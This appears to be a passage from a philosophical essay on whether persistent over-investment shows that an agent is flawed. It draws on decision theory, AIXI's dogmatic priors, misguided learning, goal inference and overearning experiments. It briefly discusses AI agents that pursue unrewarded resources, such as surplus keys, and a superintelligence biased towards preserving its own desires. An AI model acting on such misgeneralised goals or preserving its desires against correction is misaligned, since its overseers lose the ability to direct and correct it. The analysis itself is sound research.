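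Another puzzle by Arntzenius and colleagues is more troubling, because the agent in it can predict her choices correctly and still do badly. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She can eat all the pieces she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden. She cares most about staying, and then about eating as much apple as possible. Whichever other pieces she takes, she is better off taking the first one too. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple and can still stay. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway, and the first piece still gives her more apple. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

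Arntzenius and colleagues see no difficulty if Eve makes a single decision about the whole apple. She should take some large but finite number of pieces. Each piece is worth taking on its own, but it doesn't follow that she should take them all. But if she decides about one piece at a time, cannot commit herself in advance, and is sure that taking one piece won't affect whether she takes the next, they conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. They illustrate this with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Since no adviser can influence the others, each does best for Eve by telling her to take the piece.

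On their view, Eve's misfortune comes from her inability to bind herself, not from irrationality. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence of standard decision theory and argues that it has surprising implications for other debates about rational choice. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* adds that someone could exploit agents like Eve much as they could a person with circular preferences, even though Eve's preferences have no obvious defect.

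Whether Eve over-invests by her own ex ante standard depends on whether she chooses piece by piece or between whole plans. Taking each piece is the best choice at that moment, but taking none would have been better than taking them all. If Arntzenius and colleagues are right, an agent can make every choice perfectly and still carry out a plan that is far too greedy by its own standard. This is an exception to the impossibility claim as applied to whole plans, but it requires infinitely many decisions and an agent that cannot commit its later choices to a plan.

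### Discounting and the risk of ruin

Discounting often restores a best stopping point. Lattimore and Hutter describe another agent that faces the same rising rewards but has a constant discount factor, γ. It values the reward after *t* steps at γ^*t* × (*t* + 1)/(*t* + 2). Its best plan is to wait two steps and take 3/4 if γ = 0.9, or to wait 30 steps if γ = 0.999. It never changes its mind, because the passage of time does not affect how it compares two future dates.

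Lattimore and Hutter also prove that a best plan exists whenever the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, its reward at each step stays between 0 and 1, and the expected value of everything after a given step shrinks to zero as that step gets later. With rewards bounded this way, discounting at a constant rate always satisfies the last condition. The growing machine's yearly output has no upper limit, so discounting at 3% doesn't guarantee a best plan.

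A higher discount rate would stop the machine from preparing endlessly, but it would also change what the machine values and could make it reject good investments. Hutter notes that an agent with γ = 0.95 cannot plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead, and that for any such limit there is a task that requires looking further. Looking five steps ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

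A risk of ruin is a fact about the world, so accounting for it doesn't change the agent's values. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that discounting suits a process with a constant chance of ending at any time, such as a robot that may break down. This risk gives a real agent a good reason not to wait forever, but it removes the incentive to keep postponing only if it exceeds the rate of growth. With 5% growth and a 3% risk, a plan to switch after 200 years has a higher expected output than a plan to switch after 100, even though the agent has only about a 1 in 400 chance of surviving that long. If it keeps postponing the switch, it will almost certainly be ruined before it produces anything.

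### Finite resources and bounded utility

Real growth also slows as resources run short. Suppose the machine's growth starts at about 5% a year but falls steadily as its capacity approaches 1,000 times its original level. If it discounts at 1% a year, it should switch when its growth rate falls to 1%. This happens after about 166 years, when its capacity reaches 800 times the original.

But finite resources alone don't guarantee a best stopping point. Without a discount, a deadline or a risk of ruin, the machine could keep approaching the limit without reaching it, and each later switch would eventually make up for the delay. Hutter's agent has this problem even though its reward can never exceed 1.

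An agent with finitely many plans always has a best one, or several tied for best. Arntzenius and colleagues give the example of choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe. An agent with a limited lifetime and finitely many possible actions at each step also has finitely many plans. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an agent's lifetime as "in practice always large but finite". The finite number of plans seems the best defence of the impossibility claim, at least for machines that someone could build.

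But the reply makes the diagnosis claim harder to apply. If Hutter's agent is an ideal maximiser and lives for a million steps, it will wait until the last one and receive 0.999999, because it loses nothing by waiting and gains a tiny extra reward. An observer would see it do nothing for 999,999 steps when it could have had 0.999 after a thousand.

Some philosophers hold that a rational agent's utility must have an upper limit, whatever its resources. *Trust in Bayes*, a post on a rationality forum, discusses an argument by Vann McGee that an agent without such a limit will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. In a version by Arntzenius and colleagues, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. The first bet pays $3 if the coin lands tails on the first toss. The second loses $4 if tails comes on the first toss but pays $9 if it comes on the second, and the third loses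 $10 if it comes on the second but pays $21 if it comes on the third. Further bets follow the same pattern with ever higher stakes. Each bet has a positive expected value, but an agent that accepts them all loses $1 overall, whenever tails comes up.

An upper limit on utility would prevent this, because the bets would eventually have to offer more than the limit allows. It doesn't guarantee a best time to stop investing, as Hutter's example shows, but it makes the choice of when to stop less important. An agent that waits until the hundredth step receives 0.99, so no other plan could give more than 0.01 extra. If utility is limited and the agent also faces a constant risk of ruin, there is a best time to stop. For example, with a 1% risk at each step, the best time to take Lattimore and Hutter's rising rewards is after eight or nine steps.

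Arntzenius and colleagues are unwilling to require that utility have a limit. They imagine someone who would choose any chance of a longer life, however small, over a guaranteed dollar if the extra life were long enough. This person's preferences seem coherent, but only an unlimited utility function can represent them. A designer could still give a machine a limited utility function, but that would be a choice about its goals, not a requirement of rationality.

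### Committing to a date

An agent that can bind itself has a simpler remedy, which is to commit irrevocably to a switching date. The man in Purgatory could commit to a million days in Hell followed by two million in Heaven, and Eve could commit to a million pieces of apple. The commitment has to be very reliable. If Eve had even a tiny, independent chance of giving in at each later piece, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many pieces.

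Binding prevents the worst outcome but doesn't determine which date to choose, since a later one would always be better. Arntzenius and colleagues compare the agent to a donkey that stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and will go to one of them rather than starve. If utility has an upper limit, they suggest picking a very large number, which gets the agent close to that limit. If it has none, they think we can only rank the choices and cannot say which one is rational.

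An agent without a best plan can therefore act reasonably, but only by accepting a plan it knows it could improve. A machine that committed to starting production in 10,000 years would be doing this. Until then, it could behave exactly like a machine that kept postponing production and would never make a box.

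## Mistaken beliefs about what investment will return

The growing machines in the previous examples knew exactly how fast their capacity would grow. Real agents have to estimate that rate, and even an ideal maximiser can estimate it badly, because its probabilities can be coherent without being accurate. This leads to another objection to the diagnosis claim. An agent with unlimited computing power and exactly the goal its designer intended may still invest too much, judged by the true probabilities, because it expects too much from its tools.

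In the original workshop, each hour of toolmaking added a twentieth of a box to the machine's hourly rate, and the best plan was to spend 40 of the 100 hours on tools. Suppose the machine still believes this, but an hour of toolmaking really adds only a fiftieth of a box. It spends 40 hours on tools and expects to make 180 boxes in the other 60. Instead it makes 60 × 1.8 = 108 boxes. If it had stopped making tools after 25 hours, it would have made 75 × 1.5 = 112.5 boxes.

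The table shows what happens to a machine that spends 40 hours on tools when the true gain is something else.

| True gain per hour of toolmaking (boxes an hour) | Best number of hours on tools | Boxes under the best plan | Boxes with 40 hours on tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 45 | 302.5 | 300 |
| 1/20 | 40 | 180 | 180 |
| 1/30 | 35 | 140.8 | 140 |
| 1/50 | 25 | 112.5 | 108 |
| 1/100 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
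| 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 |

Even a large mistake can do little harm. For example, a machine that overestimates the gain from its tools by a factor of two and a half loses only 4% of its output. But the loss becomes serious when the tools are nearly useless.

This machine's beliefs don't contradict one another, so nobody could trap it in a set of bets that together lose whatever happens. But it would bet at even odds that it will make more than 150 boxes, and it would probably lose. The diagnosis claim concerns *persistent* over-investment, so a single mistake of this kind doesn't refute it. The objection works only if the mistake can persist despite the evidence.

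### When experience corrects the mistake

Suppose the workshop reopens repeatedly for 100 hours at a time, and the machine starts each session without tools. At first it assigns a 99% probability to a gain of 1/20 and 1% to the true gain, 1/50. Its output also varies for other reasons, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 36 boxes.

In the first run it makes 108 boxes. That is two standard deviations below what it expected but exactly the average for a gain of 1/50, so the result is about 7.4 times as likely if the gain is 1/50. The machine's odds in favour of 1/20 fall from 99:1 to about 13:1. If its output matches the true average in every run and it plans each run separately, it spends about 40 hours on tools in the second run, 37 in the third, 31 in the fourth and 27 in the fifth. A machine that initially gave the true gain a one-in-a-million chance would need only seven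 runs to consider it more likely than not.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on their theorem, describes two agents that start with different beliefs and watch the same endless stream of data. If neither agent rules out anything the other thinks possible, both can be certain that their forecasts of the whole future will converge. The theorem also applies to one agent's beliefs and the true probabilities, so the agent's forecasts become accurate as long as it hasn't ruled out anything that could really happen. Giving the true hypothesis any probability above zero is enough to meet this condition.

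The lecture simulates a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One agent starts with a 1/9 probability of heads and the other with 8/9. After 600 flips, 386 of them heads, their probabilities of heads on the next flip are 63.5% and 64.7%. QuantEcon notes that the theorem doesn't strictly cover this case. Both agents spread their belief smoothly over every possible bias, so they assign zero probability to a bias of exactly 65%, and a different theorem explains why they converge. *Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that a prior spread around the truth in this way is enough for accurate forecasts of the near future at almost all times. Such forecasts are usually all an agent needs to decide how many tools to make for the next run.

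Convergence can also fail completely. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the theorem's condition as agreement about which events are possible. A machine that is certain of a gain of 1/20 doesn't meet this condition. It would expect 180 boxes in every run, make about 108, attribute the difference to bad luck, and spend 40 hours on tools next time.

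### Fears that the agent never tests

An agent can keep making the same mistake even without absolute certainty. Blackwell and Dubins considered agents that watch data they don't influence. An investor does influence its data, because it sees the results of only the investments it makes.

Suppose the workshop machine has learned that 40 hours on tools yields 108 boxes, and it correctly expects that 25 hours would yield 112.5. But it also thinks there is a 5% chance that spending less than 40 hours on tools would wreck the workshop for good. Switching to 25 hours would therefore yield an average of only 0.95 × 112.5 = 106.9 boxes a run, so the machine sticks to 40. Any probability of disaster above 4% would have the same effect. In fact there is no danger, but a run with 40 hours of toolmaking turns out the same whether or not there is, so after a thousand runs the machine still puts the danger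 at 5%. It has over-invested in every run, even though it gave the truth a probability of 95% throughout.

Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves a much more extreme version of this for AIXI, the theoretical agent with unlimited computation. AIXI's *prior*, its probabilities before it has any evidence, gives some weight to every environment a computer could simulate. Leike and Hutter choose an arbitrary policy and add extra weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy. As soon as the agent does anything else, this environment sends it to "hell", where its reward is zero for ever. They call the altered prior a *dogmatic prior*.

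In the proof, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the hell environment has a share of 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight, for any small number ε. If ε is 0.01, this share is about 99%, so the agent can expect at most about 0.0099 from disobeying. As long as it expects more than 0.01 from following the policy, obeying is its only optimal action. While the agent obeys, the hell environment's predictions match those of its other beliefs, so obeying gives it no evidence about hell.

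The policy can be any computable one, however poor. For instance, AIXI could keep predicting only a third of the digits in a binary sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half right. It could also keep playing any slot machine that pays something on average, even if a much better one were available. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to more classes of environments.

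A dogmatic prior could therefore make a flawless maximiser spend far too much time on tools in every run, but it could not guarantee that the maximiser would make tools for ever and never produce anything. As AIXI follows a policy, its estimate of what that policy will earn becomes accurate. An agent that kept earning nothing would eventually expect less than ε from continuing with the policy, and so would expect to lose little by trying something else.

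The length of the agent's horizon matters too. Leike and Hutter note that an agent which cares only about the next step does learn to predict sequences, since no threat of later punishment can deter it. They also note that in environments where an agent can recover from any mistake, one whose horizon keeps growing ends up acting almost optimally. A fear that the agent never tests therefore does the most damage when the agent cares about the distant future and thinks the harm would be permanent.

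One remedy for mistaken beliefs is to make the agent explore more, but this makes an ideal maximiser do worse by its own ex ante standard, because it already runs every experiment it thinks is worthwhile. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp that explores more and, on average over time, comes to act almost optimally whatever its prior. But it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

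### Learning the wrong lesson

Some agents learn from their results and end up further from the truth. Robert Berk (1966) studied observers whose hypotheses are all false. As the data accumulate, such an observer becomes confident in whichever hypothesis predicts them best. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) examines what happens if the observer also acts on its conclusions and so changes the data.

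Their agent is certain that its ability is higher than it really is. In one example, an overconfident member of a team is disappointed with the team's results. Since he doesn't doubt himself, he concludes that his teammates are less talented or lazier than he thought, and does more of the work himself. This makes the results worse, which he takes as further evidence against his teammates.

The same thing can happen in the workshop. Suppose an hour of toolmaking adds a thirtieth of a box to the hourly rate, but the machine is certain that it adds a twentieth. The machine is less sure how fast it works without tools, though it initially estimates this rate correctly at one box an hour. After each run, it revises this estimate to fit the latest result. The table leaves out random variation.

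| Run | Hours on tools | Boxes expected | Boxes made | New estimate of the rate without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 180 | 140 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 46.7 | 142.2 | 136.3 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 47.8 | 136.4 | 135.4 | 0.20 |
| Eventually | 48 | 135.2 | 135.2 | 0.20 |

The best plan is to spend 35 hours making tools, which yields 140.8 boxes. The machine starts close to this, at 40 hours, but after a disappointing first run it concludes that it is very unproductive without tools and spends longer making them. It would have done better to keep its original beliefs and stay at 40 hours.

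By the end its forecasts are exactly right, so nothing seems wrong. Heidhues and colleagues call this a *stable belief*. They prove that even with infinitely many results, the random variation the agent infers from them has the distribution it expects. A run with only 20 hours of toolmaking would surprise the machine, which would expect 96 boxes and make 133. But it has no reason to try one, because it thinks the run would lose it 39 boxes and it has no doubts about its tools that the run could settle.

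Heidhues and colleagues also find that the more harm a wrong action does, the further the agent ends up from the right one, because it has to become more pessimistic about everything else to explain the worse results. Underconfidence is much less dangerous. In their main example, an overconfident agent can lose many times the amount by which it overrates itself, while an underconfident agent loses no more than the amount by which it underrates itself.

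Laboratory evidence supports the theory. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* found that letting overconfident people experiment and gather new information didn't help them, and sometimes made their beliefs worse.

This kind of learning doesn't always lead to over-investment. The workshop machine makes too many tools because two of its beliefs have opposite effects on its plan. It should make more tools the better it thinks they are, and fewer the faster it thinks it works without them. In another example by Heidhues and colleagues, a student who overrates his own talent gets disappointing grades, concludes that effort brings little reward, and studies less. He under-invests in knowledge, although his mistake about himself is much like the machine's about its tools.

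### Why overestimates are easier to correct

Most mistaken agents are not certain of anything, and what they learn depends on the direction of their mistake. A machine that overrates its tools makes some and soon sees that they add less than it expected. Another machine believes that an hour of toolmaking adds only 1/120 of a box to its hourly rate, when it really adds 1/20. It therefore makes no tools and produces 100 boxes in every run, when it could have produced 180. It never discovers its mistake, because 100 boxes is what it expected to produce.

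A learner that pursues options it thinks are good and avoids those it thinks are bad will correct its overestimates but not its underestimates (Denrell 2024, *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*). *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March 2001) named this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. The paper offered the effect as an alternative explanation for behaviour that people usually attribute to a dislike of risk or change.

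Agents that process their evidence perfectly can show the effect too. Suppose good tools succeed at 70% of jobs and bad ones at 30%, while working by hand succeeds at 45%. An agent has a tool that is equally likely to be good or bad, and for each job the agent picks the method that is more likely to succeed. It starts with the tool, which it expects to succeed half the time. Once the tool's failures outnumber its successes by one, the chance that it is good drops to 30%. Its expected success rate is then 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 30% = 42%, so the agent goes back to working by hand and learns nothing more about the tool.

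Every agent with a bad tool eventually reaches this point and gives the tool up, after 2.5 jobs on average, so in the long run none of them over-invests. But 43% of agents with good tools also reach it and give them up permanently. An agent that planned ahead would be more patient, because each trial also provides information. If it waited until failures outnumbered successes by three, it would abandon a good tool only 8% of the time, but it would use a bad one for 7.5 jobs on average.

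Denrell proves that the bias remains even if a learner only chooses an option less often when it seems inferior, rather than abandoning it. He also shows that, in the settings he considers, most Bayesian learners underestimate an option's expected value.

This supports the diagnosis claim. Because of the optimizer's curse, an agent will often start with tools it has overrated, but using them gives it the evidence it needs to stop. Mistaken beliefs should therefore cause lasting under-investment more often than lasting over-investment. If an agent keeps investing in tools that fail quickly and visibly every time, ordinary optimism is a poor explanation, and a flaw in its computation, training or goal becomes more likely.

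The argument depends on how soon the agent sees results. In the workshop, the machine finishes making tools before it makes any boxes, so it discovers only in the 41st hour that it makes 1.8 boxes an hour instead of 3. By then it can't recover the time it has spent. If it could measure its speed after ten hours of toolmaking, and measuring took no time, it would find a rate of 1.2 instead of 1.5, work out the true gain, and stop at 25 hours without losing anything. In long projects, the delay can last almost an agent's whole life. The machine that had 1,000 days and grew by 5% a day made its first box after 980 of them. If its enlarged capacity turned out to be bad at making boxes, it would have over-invested for years before it had any evidence of this.

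Delays also matter when an agent makes many small investments. If the result of each job with the tool arrived only after 50 further jobs, an agent with a bad tool would use it at least 50 times after the first job before giving it up. An agent that did only 50 jobs in its life would use it for all of them. An observer would see persistent over-investment, even though the agent responded perfectly to the evidence it had.

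Precautions can reverse the hot stove effect, because investing in them can keep an agent from learning whether they are needed. If a company hires guards and has no burglaries, the guards may be deterring burglars, or there may be no burglars to deter. The company would learn more by dismissing the guards. The machine that fears for its workshop is in the same position, and much instrumental capacity consists of reserves, spare parts and defences that agents keep in case something goes wrong.

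### Whether a bad prior is a flaw

Defenders of the diagnosis claim can reply that an agent with a dogmatic prior or a false certainty is misspecified, because its designer should have given it better beliefs to start with.

Some researchers who study such agents use similar language. Leike and Hutter say we should consider the constructions behind their bad priors unnatural. Heidhues and colleagues describe their agent's model of the world as misspecified. They also consider a version in which the agent becomes overconfident through biased learning, and call this "not a fully rational model" either. The reply is especially plausible for machines, since a designer chose either the prior or the training that produced it.

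It is hard to say which priors are bad without knowing the truth in advance. Coherence is not a sufficient test, because a dogmatic prior is also coherent. In a later paper, Miller and Sanchirico argue that Bayesian updating has no real content until someone restricts the beliefs an agent may start with. They call such restrictions "extra rational" and suggest basing them on our best understanding of how people behave.

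For AIXI, the usual restriction is to give more weight to environments that a short computer program can describe. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and an unusual language can make a strange environment look simple. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find a natural language by comparing how easily each language can simulate the others, but the calculation never settles on a stable ranking. Another proposal is to accept only languages that translate easily to and from a reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference. Even a dogmatic language can be close to an ordinary one in this sense: with ε at 0.01, a program in the ordinary language needs only seven extra bits to run in the dogmatic one.

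The defenders' reply saves the diagnosis claim only by widening it. "Misspecified" originally meant having the wrong goal, and now it also covers having the wrong beliefs. If an agent has unlimited computation, the right goal, a best plan available and the ability to stick to it, then it can over-invest by the true probabilities only if its beliefs are wrong. The wider claim is therefore close to being true by definition, and it gives a designer less guidance. More computing power might fix a bounded agent, and a better reward function might fix one with the wrong goal, but neither would help the machine that believes it is too risky to spend less than 40 hours on tools. That machine needs evidence which, by its own estimate, it has good reason not to collect.

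The wider claim also implies that some agents are defective when few people would call them so. A careful engineer might take a 5% chance of disaster seriously, yet in the workshop that belief is enough to make the machine over-invest for ever. The belief is harder to criticise than certainty about an untested tool or a 99% expectation of hell. A defender who calls the machine misspecified has to say what probability it should have started with, and what evidence it had for choosing that number instead of 5%.

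## Whether behaviour can show which kind of agent it is

Someone who applies the diagnosis claim usually sees what an agent does but not its goal or its probabilities. Suppose an observer watches the workshop machine for 100 hours. It spends 40 of them on tools, although each hour of toolmaking adds only a fiftieth of a box to its hourly rate and 25 hours would be best. At least five kinds of machine would do this:

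- A long-horizon machine will keep the workshop for another 30 hours after the observer leaves. With 130 hours in total, 40 is exactly the right number to spend on tools.
- A mistaken machine is an ideal maximiser that believes each hour of toolmaking adds a twentieth of a box.
- A tool-loving machine is an ideal maximiser with true beliefs, but it values an hour's worth of tools for their own sake as much as 0.6 of a box.
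- A habitual machine learned to spend 40 hours on tools in workshops where this was best, and still does so.
- A hurried machine has time to compare only two plans, making no tools and making them for 40 hours, and picks the better one.

All five machines behave identically during those 100 hours, even though the long-horizon machine is not over-investing and the tool-loving machine over-invests only by the standard of someone who wants boxes.

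### Every agent maximises something

Watching for longer does not solve the problem by itself, because any agent's behaviour perfectly maximises some utility function. *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (Rohin Shah, 2018) shows this by defining a utility function *U*(*h*, *a*) that equals 1 if the agent would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The agent then scores 1 at every step, and any agent that acted differently would score less. Even a machine that hoards tools for ever perfectly maximises the function built from its own actions. Behaviour can therefore count as over-investment by the agent's own standard only if the observer limits what the agent might want.

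Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that a pattern of behaviour can be possible for a maximiser but still improbable. She also argues that an agent whose behaviour looks coherent may be incoherent inside. In her example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for less than it could have had for $5. The program might have wanted this sequence of deals, but if it wants good memberships and low prices, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standard.

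Grace compares this with two couples in parked cars. One couple are enjoying a chat, and the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but for different reasons, and the second will probably drive off in time. This seems right, and it means that evidence about an agent's internal workings can settle questions that its past behaviour can't.

An observer who sees only behaviour can still treat some goals as more probable than others, but needs a basis for those probabilities. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later, but not towards acquiring resources. If that is the right starting point, hoarding is a clue to what an agent wants.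 But few people would think that the desires of a machine built to make paperclips were random, and an observer who initially assumed that the agent wanted boxes would more readily conclude that its hoarding was a mistake.

### Inferring goals and mistakes together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the 40 hours, as most people would, doesn't work either. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and errors. An explanation fits the agent's behaviour π if *p*(*R*) = π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the explanation fit, so behaviour alone can't rule out any goal, even if the observer knows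 what the agent would do in every situation.

Three explanations are always available:

- The agent wants nothing and would behave this way whatever it wanted.
- The agent wants to take exactly the actions it takes, and always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These three explanations are absurd but very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Each explanation needs a program only slightly longer than one that describes the behaviour itself. No explanation can be much shorter than that, since it has to reproduce the behaviour.

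Reversing both the agent's goal and how it chooses plans also turns a sensible explanation into another that is about as simple. A machine that wants boxes and plans well behaves exactly like one that hates boxes and always picks the plan it likes least. Simplicity therefore can't even be used to tell whether the agent wants boxes or wants to avoid them.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation of human behaviour is much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, people will pay more for goods after seeing irrelevant high numbers, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is qualitative, and they present its conclusion as a conjecture. It may not apply to a machine that simply maximises boxes, whose true explanation could be about as short as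 any other. But the absurd explanations would still be nearly as short, so the observer would have little reason to reject them on grounds of simplicity.

People routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone does not supply these assumptions. They also vary, since Americans and Indians in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

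Separating an agent's goal from the quality of its planning is much easier if the observer already knows one of them. If the observer can assume that the agent plans perfectly, they can work out its goal by watching it in enough different environments, apart from differences that don't affect its choices. An observer who knows the agent's goal and beliefs can measure how far its plans fall short. But observers can't infer both the goal and the quality of planning from the same behaviour. To show that an agent over-invests by its own standard, they therefore need independent evidence of its goal.

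An observer can read the utility function of a hand-written program. A trained agent's reward function is much weaker evidence of its goals, because an agent can learn to collect surplus keys even though only chests earn reward. Researchers may need to examine the agent's internal activity instead, as Sun and colleagues did to predict when language models needed tools. Experimenters can ask people about their goals or give them one, though people may not adopt the goal they are given.

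### Five tests for the workshop

If the observer is willing to assume that the machine is one of the five described above, experiments can show which one it is. There are five obvious changes to try:

- make the end worthless, by announcing that the buyer will destroy every box, so that the machine would do better to switch off and save a little power;
- shorten the horizon, by announcing that the workshop will close for good after 50 hours;
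- make tools plentiful, by giving the machine 100 hours' worth of them at the start;
- tell the machine that an hour of toolmaking really adds a fiftieth of a box;
- give the machine more time to think before it starts.

The table shows how many hours each machine should then spend making tools. The figures follow from the definitions of the machines and are not experimental results. They assume that each machine believes what the observer tells it, though the habitual machine doesn't act on it.

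| Machine | No change | Boxes worthless | Closes after 50 hours | Free tools | True returns | More thinking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Mistaken | 40 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Tool-loving | 40 | 100 | 15 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Habitual | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Hurried | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 25 |

No single test separates all five machines, but three tests together do: making boxes worthless, supplying the true returns and allowing more time to think. No change to the closing time can separate the mistaken machine, which has a false belief about tools, from the tool-loving machine. If the workshop is open for *T* hours, both spend *T*/2 − 10 hours on tools, for any *T* above 20.

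The wording of the announcement matters too. If the observer said only that the workshop would close 50 hours earlier than planned, the long-horizon machine would expect 80 hours and spend 15 of them on tools, like the mistaken and tool-loving machines. An observer who doesn't know the agent's horizon therefore has to say exactly when the workshop will close.

Providing free tools identifies only the habitual machine. The tool-loving machine stops making tools because its free ones let it produce three boxes an hour, and its liking for tools is too weak to outweigh that. It would continue if it valued an hour's worth of tools at more than one box. In Keys and Chests, picking up a key takes only a few steps, so plentiful keys could reveal a much weaker liking for keys.

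A failure to respond is harder to interpret than a response. If the mistaken machine were completely certain about its tools, it would ignore the correct figure, just as it would ignore a series of disappointing runs. A hurried agent might use extra time badly, as language models did when longer reasoning made them count fruit less accurately.

The list of candidates may also be incomplete. The machine that feared wrecking its workshop if it spent less than 40 hours on tools would give the same results as the long-horizon machine in the three most useful tests. Announcing that the workshop would close after exactly 100 hours would separate them, because the long-horizon machine would cut its toolmaking to 25 hours and the fearful one would not. But an observer would think of this test only after considering that a machine might have this fear. The tests are therefore still subject to Armstrong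 and Mindermann's argument, and they are useful because the observer has already ruled out most of the things a machine might want.

### Rats that press for food they no longer want

For decades, psychologists have run laboratory experiments in which they make an end worthless. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then gave some of the rats injections that made them ill after eating the pellets, until those rats refused to eat them. Finally, they returned the lever but delivered no pellets. Withholding the pellets was important because a rat that received one and disliked it could have learned from that to stop pressing. Without pellets, it had to rely on what it already knew about the lever and the food.

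Rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than rats that had not, as expected if they were pressing to get food. Adams then varied the amount of training and found that making the pellets unpleasant still reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but made little difference after 500. Dickinson and others concluded that long training had turned an action aimed at food into a habit triggered by the lever.

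The rats with more training resemble the habitual machine, but the result could have other explanations. A rat in a bare cage has little else to do, so a useless press wastes almost nothing. Pressing might also have become enjoyable in itself, in which case the rat would be more like the tool-loving machine. One test would be whether the rat learned something new to reach the lever, such as opening a door, because a desire for the lever should lead to new actions and not just the repetition we would expect from habit.

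Even if the rats did act from habit, the habit might be a good one for an animal with limited time to think. Food that has been safe 500 times seldom becomes poisonous, so rechecking its value before every press could waste effort. A bounded-optimal program might also skip the check. It is also unclear how far the result extends to people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce similar habits in people.

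### Earning more chocolate than people eat

In *Overearning*, Hsee and colleagues (2013) tested directly whether people over-invest. They thought this was difficult to study in ordinary life because it is hard to say how much a person ought to earn. A person may have good reasons for working a lot, such as saving for retirement, preparing for emergencies or leaving money to heirs (Chicago Booth, *Why You're Working Too Hard*). Hsee and colleagues designed an experiment in which none of these reasons applied.

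In the first phase, people could listen to pleasant music or press a key to interrupt it with an unpleasant noise. Some earned a chocolate for every 20 noises, and others for every 120. In the second phase, they could eat what they had earned. According to Chuniversiteit, a website that summarises research, they knew all this in advance, they had to leave behind any chocolates they didn't eat, and their only goal was to make themselves as happy as possible. The experimenters specified the end, made the means useless for anything else and set a fixed time horizon.

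The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that people who had to listen to 20 noises to earn each chocolate earned about 11 and ate about four. They therefore listened to about 140 noises for chocolates they did not eat. When the researchers described the procedure to other people and asked how many chocolates they would need to feel satisfied, the best number was four.

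Uncertainty about how hungry they would be could justify the participants' extra chocolates only if their possible appetites were very uneven, with a small chance of wanting a great many. The newsvendor model gives a rough check. Someone who thinks every appetite from zero up to some maximum is equally likely, and never earns more than that maximum, should expect to eat at least half of what they earn, however little the noise bothers them. The participants ate only about 36%.

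Perhaps some people enjoyed pressing the key. To test this, Hsee and colleagues ran another experiment in which earning a chocolate took only ten noises. After earning 12 chocolates, some participants received a message saying they had reached the limit but could still listen to the noise. They listened to less noise than people without a limit and rated themselves as happier. This is good evidence that people were not pressing the key for its own sake. It doesn't rule out that they enjoyed earning chocolates, since the limit also stopped them from earning more. But if they did enjoy it, it is surprising that they were happier when they had to stop.

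The happiness ratings are the strongest evidence because they measure the end separately from the behaviour. They are imperfect, since a message announcing that someone has reached the limit might itself be pleasant. The researchers also found that prompting people to consider the consequences of accumulating could interrupt it. The hurried machine would respond in the same way if it had more time to think.

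Hsee and colleagues attribute the results to "mindless accumulation", a tendency to work until one feels tired rather than until one has enough. They speculate that it goes back to times when people could rarely accumulate too much. If so, the participants resemble an agent that learned to collect keys when keys were scarce. But the experiment doesn't test this history, and a person who failed to think ahead would behave the same way.

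*Overearning another reason not to believe everything you read in the newspapers*, a post by the consultancy Aubrey Daniels, says that the experiment's design has too many flaws for the findings to be taken seriously and that the researchers generalise too widely from a narrow task. The second complaint is reasonable, because chocolates that people must leave behind are very different from money, which they can keep for years and use for almost anything. The experiment makes it likely that people sometimes over-invest by their own standard, but it can't show that a particular person who works long hours is doing so.

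### How close advanced AI will come to the ideal

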